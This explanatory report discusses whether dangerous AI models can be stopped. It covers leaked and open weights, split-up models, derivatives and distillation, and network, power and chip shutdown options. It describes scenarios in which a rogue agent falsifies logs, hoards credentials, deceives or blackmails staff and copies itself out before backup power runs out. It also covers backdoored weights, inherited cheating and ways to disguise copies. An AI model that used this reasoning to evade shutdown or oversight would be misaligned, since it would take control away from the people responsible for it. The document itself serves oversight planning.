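Takedown requests work better against websites than against files. A site can recognize an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but compressing the weights or converting them to another format changes the fingerprint and leaves a model that works almost as well. People also train new models from the weights, and these may be even harder for the developer to trace.

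Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, had slightly more effect. Runway, the company that had published it in 2022, deleted the model's page on Hugging Face in August 2024 without giving a public reason. Programs that fetched the weights from that address stopped working, except on machines that had already saved them. Their owners could fix this by changing the address, since other people had uploaded copies, including to Hugging Face itself.

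Many businesses now depend on files like these. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

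Replacing the models would presumably take years. A company could shut down its own serving copies in an afternoon, but it would first have to find every product that used them, then choose a substitute and test it. A government ban could push companies to do this because they can be located and have contracts to lose. It would have much less effect on a hobbyist with the file on a home computer.

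Once these companies have downloaded the weights to an American server, neither a Chinese developer nor the Chinese government can withdraw them. Either could still cut off companies that use the same model through the developer's API. But if someone had trained a hidden behavior into the weights, as in the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, the downloaded copy would include it.

### One model on many people's machines

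Published weights normally run as complete copies, each with one owner. Many owners can also share a single copy, each running only part of it. *Position Paper: Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) discusses models split across a changing pool of independently controlled computers. The "no-off problem" in the title is that no one party can stop such a model.

Petals, a research system that Alexander Borzunov and colleagues described in 2022, ran models split across volunteers' computers. Each computer held some of the model's layers, did its part of the calculation for a token, and sent the result over the internet to a computer with the next layers. Petals could run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, at about one token a second.

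Whether splitting a model makes it harder to stop depends mainly on how many spare machines there are. Suppose the model has k parts, r machines hold each part, and an authority manages to shut down each machine with probability q, independently of the others. A part is lost only if all r of its machines go down, and the model needs every part, so the chance that it survives is

(1 − qʳ)ᵏ

If a model is split into 20 parts and the authority shuts down half of the machines, the chance that the model survives is about one in a million with one machine per part. The chance rises to 53% with five machines per part and 98% with ten.

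An authority that knew which machines held which part could do much better than this. In the last case, it could stop the model by shutting down just the ten machines, out of 200, that hold one part. The model would stay off only until someone with a saved copy of that part joined the network. If participants can save all the parts, one of them could also assemble the full set of weights, and the model would then be as hard to recall as any other open-weight model.

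The paper argues that decentralization would reduce the risk from the most powerful models, partly because it would introduce new forms of governance. A supporter could point out that no single company would control a decentralized model or be able to change it secretly, and that participants who objected to its behavior could withdraw their machines. This is a reasonable answer to someone who mainly fears a company or government with too much power. It is less reassuring in an emergency, when thousands of strangers would have to agree to stop within hours and some might be earning money by staying on.

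Splitting a model also makes it slow. If each transfer between machines takes 50 milliseconds, a token that passes through 20 parts takes a second in transit, and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. An agent that needs hundreds of replies would take days to finish a task. Someone with access to a suitable server would have little reason to split the model, except to make it harder to shut down.

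### What hardware a hidden copy needs

A stolen or downloaded model can't run until someone loads it onto machines with enough memory, and most of the world's computers have too little for the largest models. Engineers can often compress a model to half a byte per weight with a modest loss of quality, but a model with a trillion weights would still take up 500 gigabytes. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 64 billion weights at that size, with no room for anything else. Phones hold far fewer, so the models on phones are much smaller than Fable 5 is likely to be.

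Determined hobbyists can run even very large models on desktop computers. In November 2025 Awni Hannun, then a researcher at Apple, ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. It produced about 15 tokens a second, which is enough for a 1,000-token reply in a little over a minute, or about 1,300 such replies a day.

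That is plenty for one person, but ChatGPT's users received about that many replies every twentieth of a second in mid-2025. So the need for hardware limits what hidden copies can do more than it prevents them from existing. Someone who wanted help with a single cyberattack might need only one copy, but running thousands of agents or selling a stolen model to the public would require many chips. Most people would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could notice the activity and close the account. Forcing a site offline against its owner's wishes is harder.

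Closed models run on the developer's private software, so a thief who took the weights would also have to steal that software or write a replacement, using the layout of the weights as a guide. This would delay a skilled team but probably not stop it.

The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. OpenAI released o4-mini, a closed model, in April 2025. Less than four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which nearly matched o4-mini on the company's main reasoning tests and can run on one chip.

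## Do fine-tuned and distilled versions outlive the original?

Derivatives of a model can keep working after its developer halts it. Someone with a full set of the model's weights can train them further and keep running the result, or someone who has saved enough of its answers can use them to train a different model without needing the original weights. Some derivatives resemble the original much more closely than others, so the developer of a dangerous model may need to stop only some of them.

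### Adapters and merged weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to make it write in a company's style. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new file as large as the old one. Many people use a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original table of weights W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A. Their product is a correction to W:

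W′ = W + BA

In GPT-3, the largest model in the LoRA experiments, one such table has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, so it contains 150,994,944 numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they contain 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304 numbers, 1/1,536 as many as the full table. Hu and colleagues corrected two tables in each layer, and the trained file, called an adapter, took up about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model.

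An adapter is useless without its base model. For an input x, the adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, and someone who has only the adapter can compute only BAx. Because B has four columns, BAx can vary in only four directions out of 12,288, which is enough to adjust a working model but far too little to replace one.

The owner can also add BA to W once and save the sum. The merged file is as large as the original and runs on ordinary software without the adapter or the base. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA from the merged weights recovers W. Anyone who still had a merged version and its adapter could therefore restore the original after every copy of it had been deleted.

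### Distillation

Distillation transfers behavior instead of weights. A student model learns to predict the same next token as a teacher model. If the teacher gives token v the probability p_T(v) and the student gives it p_S(v), a common measure of the student's error is

L = Σᵥ p_T(v) · log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

If the teacher gives "rabbit" a probability of 70%, "habit" 20% and a third word 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the error is about 0.18. It would be zero if the probabilities were identical. Training adjusts the student's weights over millions of tokens to reduce the error.

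Someone who uses another company's API usually receives only the teacher's text, not all its probabilities. They can train the student to give a high probability to each token y in that text by minimizing −log p_S(y). Over many examples, these tokens still reflect the teacher's probabilities.

With either method, the teacher is needed only during training. The finished student computes its answers from its own weights, so it would run just as well if every copy of the teacher disappeared. Switching off the teacher could interrupt a distillation still under way. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used a version in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token, so the training would stop if the teacher were switched off. But a trainer who had already saved the teacher's answers could carry on.

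| Derivative | Does the developer's halt stop it? | Does the developer know about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version that the developer hosts | Yes, if engineers include it | Yes |
| Fine-tuned version that a cloud partner hosts | Only if the partner acts | The partner does |
| Adapter on someone else's machine | No, if the owner also has the base weights | Often not |
| Merged weights on someone else's machine | No | Often not |
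| Distilled student | No, unless the developer also runs the student | Often not |

One serving copy can hold W and apply a different customer's adapter to each request, so unloading W stops all those customers' versions at once. Blocking the base model's name at the gateway might not stop them, because each customer's version normally has its own name.

### When a hosted base model retires

Companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models normally keep the resulting files, and customers depend on these companies to run the models. The companies' rules for planned retirements differ more than a customer might expect.

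OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models, so fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will stop working on January 14, 2027. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT eleven months before that date, but this didn't affect the fine-tuned versions, as participants in the OpenAI user forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated* explained to a worried customer.

Microsoft sells the same models under its own rules. It retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, and moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. But customers can keep running their fine-tuned versions of the retired model until October 1, 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI stops serving the fine-tuned versions it hosts. Existing customers can keep creating new fine-tuned versions until at least April 2027. Microsoft has already moved the end date once, from March 31, 2027, which was the date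 given in February in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on its company blog. The post also mentioned that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

A model on Microsoft's retired list can still be in use. If the surviving fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o are adapters, the chips that serve them must hold GPT-4o's original weights.

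Amazon's rules are less explicit about what happens to a customized model once its base retires. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, customers can keep using the customized model during the notice period before that date, and Amazon strongly encourages them to move before the period ends. For Google, the evidence comes from customers. In the forum thread *Vertex*, one customer copied a Google email announcing the end of Gemini 1.0 Pro "including all fine-tuned versions". According to the thread *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, another customer's tuned model had the same expiry date as its base.

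OpenAI and Microsoft can both shorten their notice periods for safety, security or compliance reasons. In an emergency, a partner that closes the base model to new requests may leave fine-tuned versions running, so the developer would have to ask each partner about those versions specifically.

### Alpaca

Alpaca, a small chatbot from Stanford, is an early example of a model made from two others. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (March 2023) started with the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, which had 7 billion weights, and 175 sample tasks written by people. They had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write more tasks of the same kind and answer them, which produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

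The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. That is a close result for a model that cost $600 to make, but with only 179 comparisons the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points, and the questions were single requests such as writing an email.

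The researchers later closed their public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters. OpenAI told developers using text-davinci-003 to switch models by January 4, 2024. By then the 52,000 examples were public, and anyone with LLaMA's weights, which had leaked, could repeat the training. The examples are still in use. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) took prompts for their experiments from the Alpaca set in October 2026, nearly three years after OpenAI withdrew the model that had written most of them.

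Alpaca's knowledge came mostly from LLaMA's training, so it was not a surviving copy of text-davinci-003. It had picked up some of text-davinci-003's traits, such as fairly short answers, but Taori and colleagues thought it made things up more often. If OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003 because of a dangerous skill, someone would have had to test Alpaca for that skill, because the 90-to-89 result would not have shown whether Alpaca had it.

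### Family trees on Hugging Face

Alpaca was one of the first of a very large number of derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and connected each model to its parents. Many of the 1.86 million have no recorded relatives, and plenty are not language models. (The most downloaded one detects explicit images.)

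The family tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantizations, which store the same weights with fewer digits. A quantization is about as close to a surviving copy as a derivative can be, but a fine-tuned version of a fine-tuned version may behave quite differently from the original. Some families on the site extend to nearly 40 generations.

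If IBM discovered a fault in Granite 3.1, it could ask Hugging Face to remove all 147 derived models at once, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded. A warning would have to pass from each uploader to the next. If 90% of uploaders passed it on, it would reach 59% of the models in the fifth generation and 1.5% of those in the fortieth.

License terms and documentation can also be lost as models are adapted. Laufer and colleagues compared the licenses of about 320,000 parent and child models and found a different license in 15% of the pairs. The changes tended to loosen the terms, which may have violated the parent's license in some cases. A child's written description was, on average, about half as long as its parent's. If a developer's license required anyone running the model to stop on request, that clause might be missing from versions made a generation or two later.

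These trees contain only the relationships that uploaders recorded, so a model distilled from a closed model through an API could appear on Hugging Face as a base model with no parent.

### Distillation through APIs

AI companies say that this kind of distillation now happens on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, roughly 300 times the number of examples used to train Alpaca. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were programming, reasoning and tool use.

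The accusations grew in September 2026. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and put the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Anthropic raised its own count to seven and attributed one campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had tried since July to extract the private reasoning OpenAI's models write before they answer. OpenAI linked part of the operation to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted.

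The accusations come from the companies' American competitors and the US government, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models learned. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to find out how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models because of it. The six companies also train their models on a lot of other text. A model that learned part of its programming skill from Claude is a weaker descendant than a merged copy of Claude would be.

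Still, a halt would not remove any abilities these student models already have. It would stop their developers from collecting more outputs from one teacher model, which might matter little. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller that lost access to one teacher could presumably switch to another company's model about as fast.

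The students may also be less safe than the teacher. Anthropic expects models distilled this way to lack its protections against misuse, such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible because a company that collects Claude's answers about programming gets few examples of refusals, and copying the answers does not copy Claude's separate safety classifiers.

### Rebuilding a retired chatbot

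Some people distill a model on a much smaller scale because they miss it. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users tried to rebuild the chatbot they had known, using their saved conversations. A user can simply give another model a few old chats, or a description of the character, and tell it to continue in the same style. A more ambitious option is to fine-tune an open-weight model on all the saved conversations.

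Someone who received 50 replies a day for two years would have an archive of 36,500, about 70% as many as Alpaca's 52,000 examples. That should be enough to teach a model the old chatbot's tone and pet phrases. But the replies all come from one person's conversations, so they give little evidence of how GPT-4o would have handled subjects that never came up, and the new model would rely on its own training for those. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from users' own reports, and users who badly want the old companion back are likely to judge the new model leniently.

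Whether the original survives in such a rebuild depends on which of the earlier definitions of an individual AI one uses. If the individual is the character, as Kulveit suggested it might be, a good imitation could count as the original. Someone worried about what GPT-4o could do would consider the imitation a different model.

### What does a student inherit?

A student model mostly learns what its examples show. If a teacher's answers contain insecure code, a student trained on them will probably write insecure code too. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also inherit traits that don't appear in its examples, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest. When they asked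 this student for its favorite animal, it chose owls far more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

The effect depended on both models having the same base. Dubiński and colleagues note that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows why the base matters. Suppose that teacher and student start from identical weights, and that fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If training minimizes the squared difference, one small step of size η moves the student's weights by δ = ηJᵀJΔ. Comparing the directions of the two changes gives

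δ · Δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers unrelated to owls. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer applies.

Later experiments mostly support this, with exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo, a research model, in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. After training, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. A student from Meta's Llama family did so in a few percent, up from zero out of 1,000 before training.

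Tang and colleagues ran thousands of tests on very small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among those was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training text, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. So a shared base is not strictly necessary, but without one, very little of the preference passes through numbers. This may not hold for ordinary prose, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait passed between model families through filtered text.

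The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a student trained on numbers generated by a Qwen model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, but in only 13% when the testers removed the standard opening instruction used in training. The untrained model's rate was 9%. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, because it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues then found it in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

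Students can also pick up traits that, unlike a taste for owls, would matter in a shutdown. Dubiński and colleagues trained Qwen students on number lists from a Qwen teacher that cheated in every game of a chess test. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the model without this training. Skills passed less completely. A student trained on a letter-counting expert's answers to unrelated questions improved its accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%, while its teacher scored 95%.

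If a developer halts a model because of a fault in its weights, the merged fine-tuned versions are the first to test, since nearly all their weights come from the original. Students on the same base come next, even those trained on carefully filtered data. A rival's student is less likely to have picked up a hidden trait, but it could easily have learned a fault that was visible in the original's answers.

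### Tracing a derivative to its source

Before anyone can test a derivative, they have to find it and recognize it. For fine-tuned models, comparing the weights directly is a good start. An investigator takes a table of weights from each model, treats the two tables as long lists of numbers, and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Fine-tuning usually changes weights so little that the result stays close to 1. For two unrelated tables of N random numbers, it is typically around 1/√N, which for a GPT-3 table is 1/12,288, or about 0.00008.

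But the comparison requires both files, and a dishonest owner can disguise one of them. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with the weights that connect to them, leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes a simple number-by-number comparison fail. More elaborate methods can undo a reordering. Long further training, or mixing in other models' weights, makes the match harder to establish.

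Unusual abilities can also reveal that a model is a copy. In 2024, the Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model that interprets images, noticed that a Stanford student project called Llama3-V could read ancient characters from bamboo strips. The developers had scanned and labeled those characters themselves and had not published the data. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as their model. Two of the students apologized and took Llama3-V down.

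Comparing weights doesn't help identify a distilled student's teacher, because the student's weights never came from the teacher. A student calling itself Claude or ChatGPT doesn't prove much either, since the public web is full of conversations with both. A better clue is a watermark, a slight statistical bias in the teacher's choice of words. Taori and colleagues put one in the output of Alpaca's demo. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Tom Sander and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student can pick up such a bias, and that a test can detect it with high confidence even if only 5% of the training text had the watermark. But the teacher's developer has to add the watermark before anyone collects the answers, and a distiller may weaken it by having another model paraphrase them.

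*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that looks for inherited traits instead of ancestors. The method identifies a hidden trait from the student's LoRA update (BA in the earlier formula), without access to the training data. An investigator would need both the base model and the update, and a company that serves a closed model has no reason to hand them over.

When a student model is closed, the teacher's developer may learn most from its own account records. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses and details of the requests, and detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Such records can show who collected the answers, but not how many models the collector has since trained on them or who else has received a copy of the data.

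## Can the network or the electricity be cut instead?

The company found to be running a model may refuse to shut it down or may have lost control of it, and the model's developer may have no access to the machines. Other people can still intervene, because every running copy needs chips and electricity, and it needs a network connection to affect anything outside the building. A different company often supplies each of these.

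### Who controls what

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort possible kill switches into levels, from chips and buildings to software and communications links. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", an organization with technical control of the switch. The owner need not be the model's developer. Most levels allow both narrow and broad actions. For example, someone can block one network address or cut the connections among many, and can disconnect a single chip in a data center or the whole building.

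For a model running in a shared data center, the options look roughly like this:

| What someone cuts | Who controls it | How precise it is | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network address | The internet provider or hosting company | Precise, until the agent gets another address | Anything else that uses the address |
| One cloud account | The cloud company | Precise, if the agent has only one account | The customer's other programs |
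| One chip or server | The cloud company or data center operator | Very precise, if someone knows which one | Other jobs on the same chips |
| One customer's racks | The data center operator | Fairly precise | Everything else the customer runs there |
| All of a site's network links | The operator, or every carrier that serves the site | Broad | Every customer's online services, though the computers stay on |
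| All power inside a data center | The operator | Broad | Every customer's computing |
| The electricity supply to a district | The utility or grid operator | Very broad | Homes, shops and possibly hospitals |

Cutting off only the model requires knowing exactly which chips it is running on. An engineer who knows that it is on eight chips in a certain rack can disconnect those eight, but one who knows only the building has to either keep searching while the model runs or cut off every customer in it.

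Cutting the network leaves the chips running, so investigators can examine the model's working memory before it disappears. The cut is also easy to reverse if it was a mistake. But any scripts the agent has already left on other companies' machines will keep running.

### Six rungs

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University rank the possible responses from first resort to last. They put cutting the grid connection last because it is the costliest and least precise.

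| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily from the network and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud company | It has accounts or tokens that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Halt the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
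| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to cut the network links | Internet carriers, exchanges and data center operators | Officials must reach many companies without missing a link, using legal powers that are untested or poorly suited |
| 6 | Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

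The sixth rung matters only when the others have failed. Colgan and colleagues see four ways this could happen: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the agent has compromised the monitoring and login systems, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. If each had an independent 10% chance, all four would occur together in one incident out of 10,000. But a capable agent could cause all of them by deceiving or blackmailing staff, falsifying the monitoring data and taking over the computers that would carry out a shutdown order.

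The white paper's main scenario concerns the mid-sized firm mentioned earlier, which runs its own version of a licensed model in a shared data center and uses it as an agent for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also collects payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs that show nothing wrong. The scenario stops short of a threat to civilization because officials facing such a threat might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

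This agent would be physically easy to stop once someone had traced it to the building. A technician who knew which racks the firm leased could open their circuit breakers in a minute without taking other customers offline. Persuading the technician's employer to allow this would be harder, because the firm is a paying customer with clean logs and could sue if the accusation turned out to be wrong. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, and that cutting power from the grid is "at best a weak backstop".

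### Backup power

The effect of cutting the power depends on where it is cut. When the grid fails, a data center's batteries take over almost instantly and typically last several minutes, which gives the diesel generators time to start. If a utility opens a switch outside the building, the site therefore just changes to its own supply. A breaker at the rack is between that backup supply and the chips, so opening it stops the chips at once. Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that disconnects the batteries too.

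Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after their grid connections failed. Backup power can also protect many data centers at once. According to AI CERTs, a company that offers AI certifications, a faulty transmission line in Northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage drops on July 10, 2024, and about 60 data centers switched to their own power. This removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the eastern US grid. The sudden loss of load was dangerous for the grid, but the data centers' customers could keep working.

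The generators would eventually run out of fuel. At about 70 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site with enough for 48 hours would have roughly 340,000 gallons. After that, it would need about 20 tanker trucks a day, which police could turn away. But an operator who wanted to protect one model could switch off everything else, and the same fuel contains enough energy to run one 15-kilowatt server for 36 years. The server wouldn't actually run that long, because diesel goes stale and large generators run poorly at such low loads, but it could still run too long for waiting to work in an emergency.

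Some new sites won't use the grid at all. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes two gas-powered sites 30 miles apart in West Texas, a 7.6-gigawatt one that Amazon is developing and one of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing with Chevron. By October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centers, according to figures in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026), though they probably won't build all of them. An electric utility couldn't cut power to such a site, but the pipeline company might be able to cut off its gas. Gas is harder to store than diesel, so this could shut a site down faster than cutting grid power to one with full diesel tanks.

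### Would the order come in time?

Colgan and colleagues found that if the US government decided tomorrow that it had to cut an escaped AI system's electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what is happening inside it, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Utilities do cut off large customers to prevent blackouts, but a data center can provide the relief the grid needs by switching to its own generators, which keep every chip running.

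A grid cut stops an agent only if

D + L + B < C

where D is the time people need to detect and locate it, L is the time they need to get and carry out an order, B is how long the backup power lasts, and C is how long the agent needs to set itself up elsewhere. Suppose detection takes six hours, the order takes 24 and the fuel lasts 48. The agent then has 78 hours, while copying its weights to another data center might take the 13 minutes calculated earlier.

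The agent would also need access to its own weights, which many agents don't have, and somewhere with enough fast memory to run them. An agent that had both could easily escape before the generators stopped. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves.

Cutting the network before the power therefore makes sense, because an agent without a connection can't copy itself elsewhere. Cutting it from outside the building is unreliable. If five carriers serve the site and each has a 95% chance of acting within the hour, the chance that all five do is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The data center's operator could instead unplug the firm's racks from the building's own network, which requires a decision from only one company. Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and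 neglecting how to carry out the decision.

### RAND's emergency options

Officials also have to agree that there is an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Their report for the American research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. They want developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures, and governments to track computing resources better.

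*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players took the roles of senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. After running it four times, RAND concluded that the government needs a detailed response plan and resilient infrastructure before a crisis.

Closing one building would not be enough to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice.

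One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The field can reach 50,000 volts per meter, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and many data centers are built roughly this way. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

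The pulses could wreck electricity grids and telephone networks that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable. He thinks cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region would probably be better where authorities know the targets.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard. Networks use a system called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach. If the biggest carriers all withdrew their announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of those carriers are outside the United States. The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target because nine of the 12 organizations that run its root servers are based in the United States. But stored copies of its records would keep many lookups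 working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Crews could also disconnect the exchanges where networks physically meet. There are more than 1,000, but Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important ones, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. Any of these shutdowns could disrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and military operations. Copies of the AI would also keep running, and people would have to find them without the internet.

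The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines that the AI was using and consume their computing power, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue copies. The vermin would also take computing power from the machines' owners, and people might lose control of either tool. Building an off switch into the tools would make them easier to remove afterward, but the rogue AI could find the switch and use it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative.

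Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a globally distributed AI reliably. He recommends planning coordinated local and national responses in advance, and says the lack of good options makes prevention more important. That seems right, since a prepared operator can open a breaker with far less damage than any of these measures would cause.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a scale of responses that runs from isolating particular systems, through shutting down networks and computing sites, to cutting power and industrial production. The last step could cause catastrophic harm, including to people on life support, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for preventing an even worse outcome. Dormant copies of the AI could start again when the power returned, so responders have to remove the AI before restoring service.

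### Preparing the switches in advance

Physical controls look more promising because the largest AI sites are few and hard to hide. Jesse Jenkins, a climate modeler at Princeton, calls them "the largest single points of consumption of electricity in history" in an *Atlantic* article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. OpenAI has announced plans for more than 30 gigawatts, which exceeds New England's record demand. If each copy of a model serving users used 15 kilowatts, one gigawatt could power about 67,000 copies. Shutting down a few such sites could therefore end most of a popular model's service, or deprive a rogue agent of the computing power to run on a huge scale, though a single copy in a rented rack would still be hard to spot.

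Cutting the electricity stops the chips however the model behaves, even if an agent has evaded the monitoring and stolen the administrators' passwords. This works best when a person can open the breaker by hand. If the breakers and generators take commands over a network, an agent that has broken into that network might block the shutdown.

Gruetzemacher recommends physically operated controls for shutting down energy infrastructure quickly. A data center operator could install such controls for its computer rooms and test them one room at a time, with the generators running. He also argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if food supplies, medicines and other essential services can withstand it.

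Engineers could also build stop controls into the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades various controls by how close they are to being usable. Data center controls, including kill switches for chips, get the highest grade, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. Controls that rely on special features in the chips themselves get the lowest, because they have no working prototypes.

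One possible design would move the expiring permits described earlier from the serving software into a secure part of each chip. With daily permits, a chip would stop within 24 hours even if its owner objected and backup generators kept it powered. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, this would work without the cooperation of the firm or the data center operator. The issuer would still have to know which chips were running the agent, and an agent that can copy itself could spread during those 24 hours.

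The permit would also apply to everything on the chip, so harmless programs would stop along with the dangerous one. If the issuer's system failed for a day, chips all over the world could stop. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued against built-in kill switches in August 2025 because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. A new design also would not affect chips that companies have already installed.

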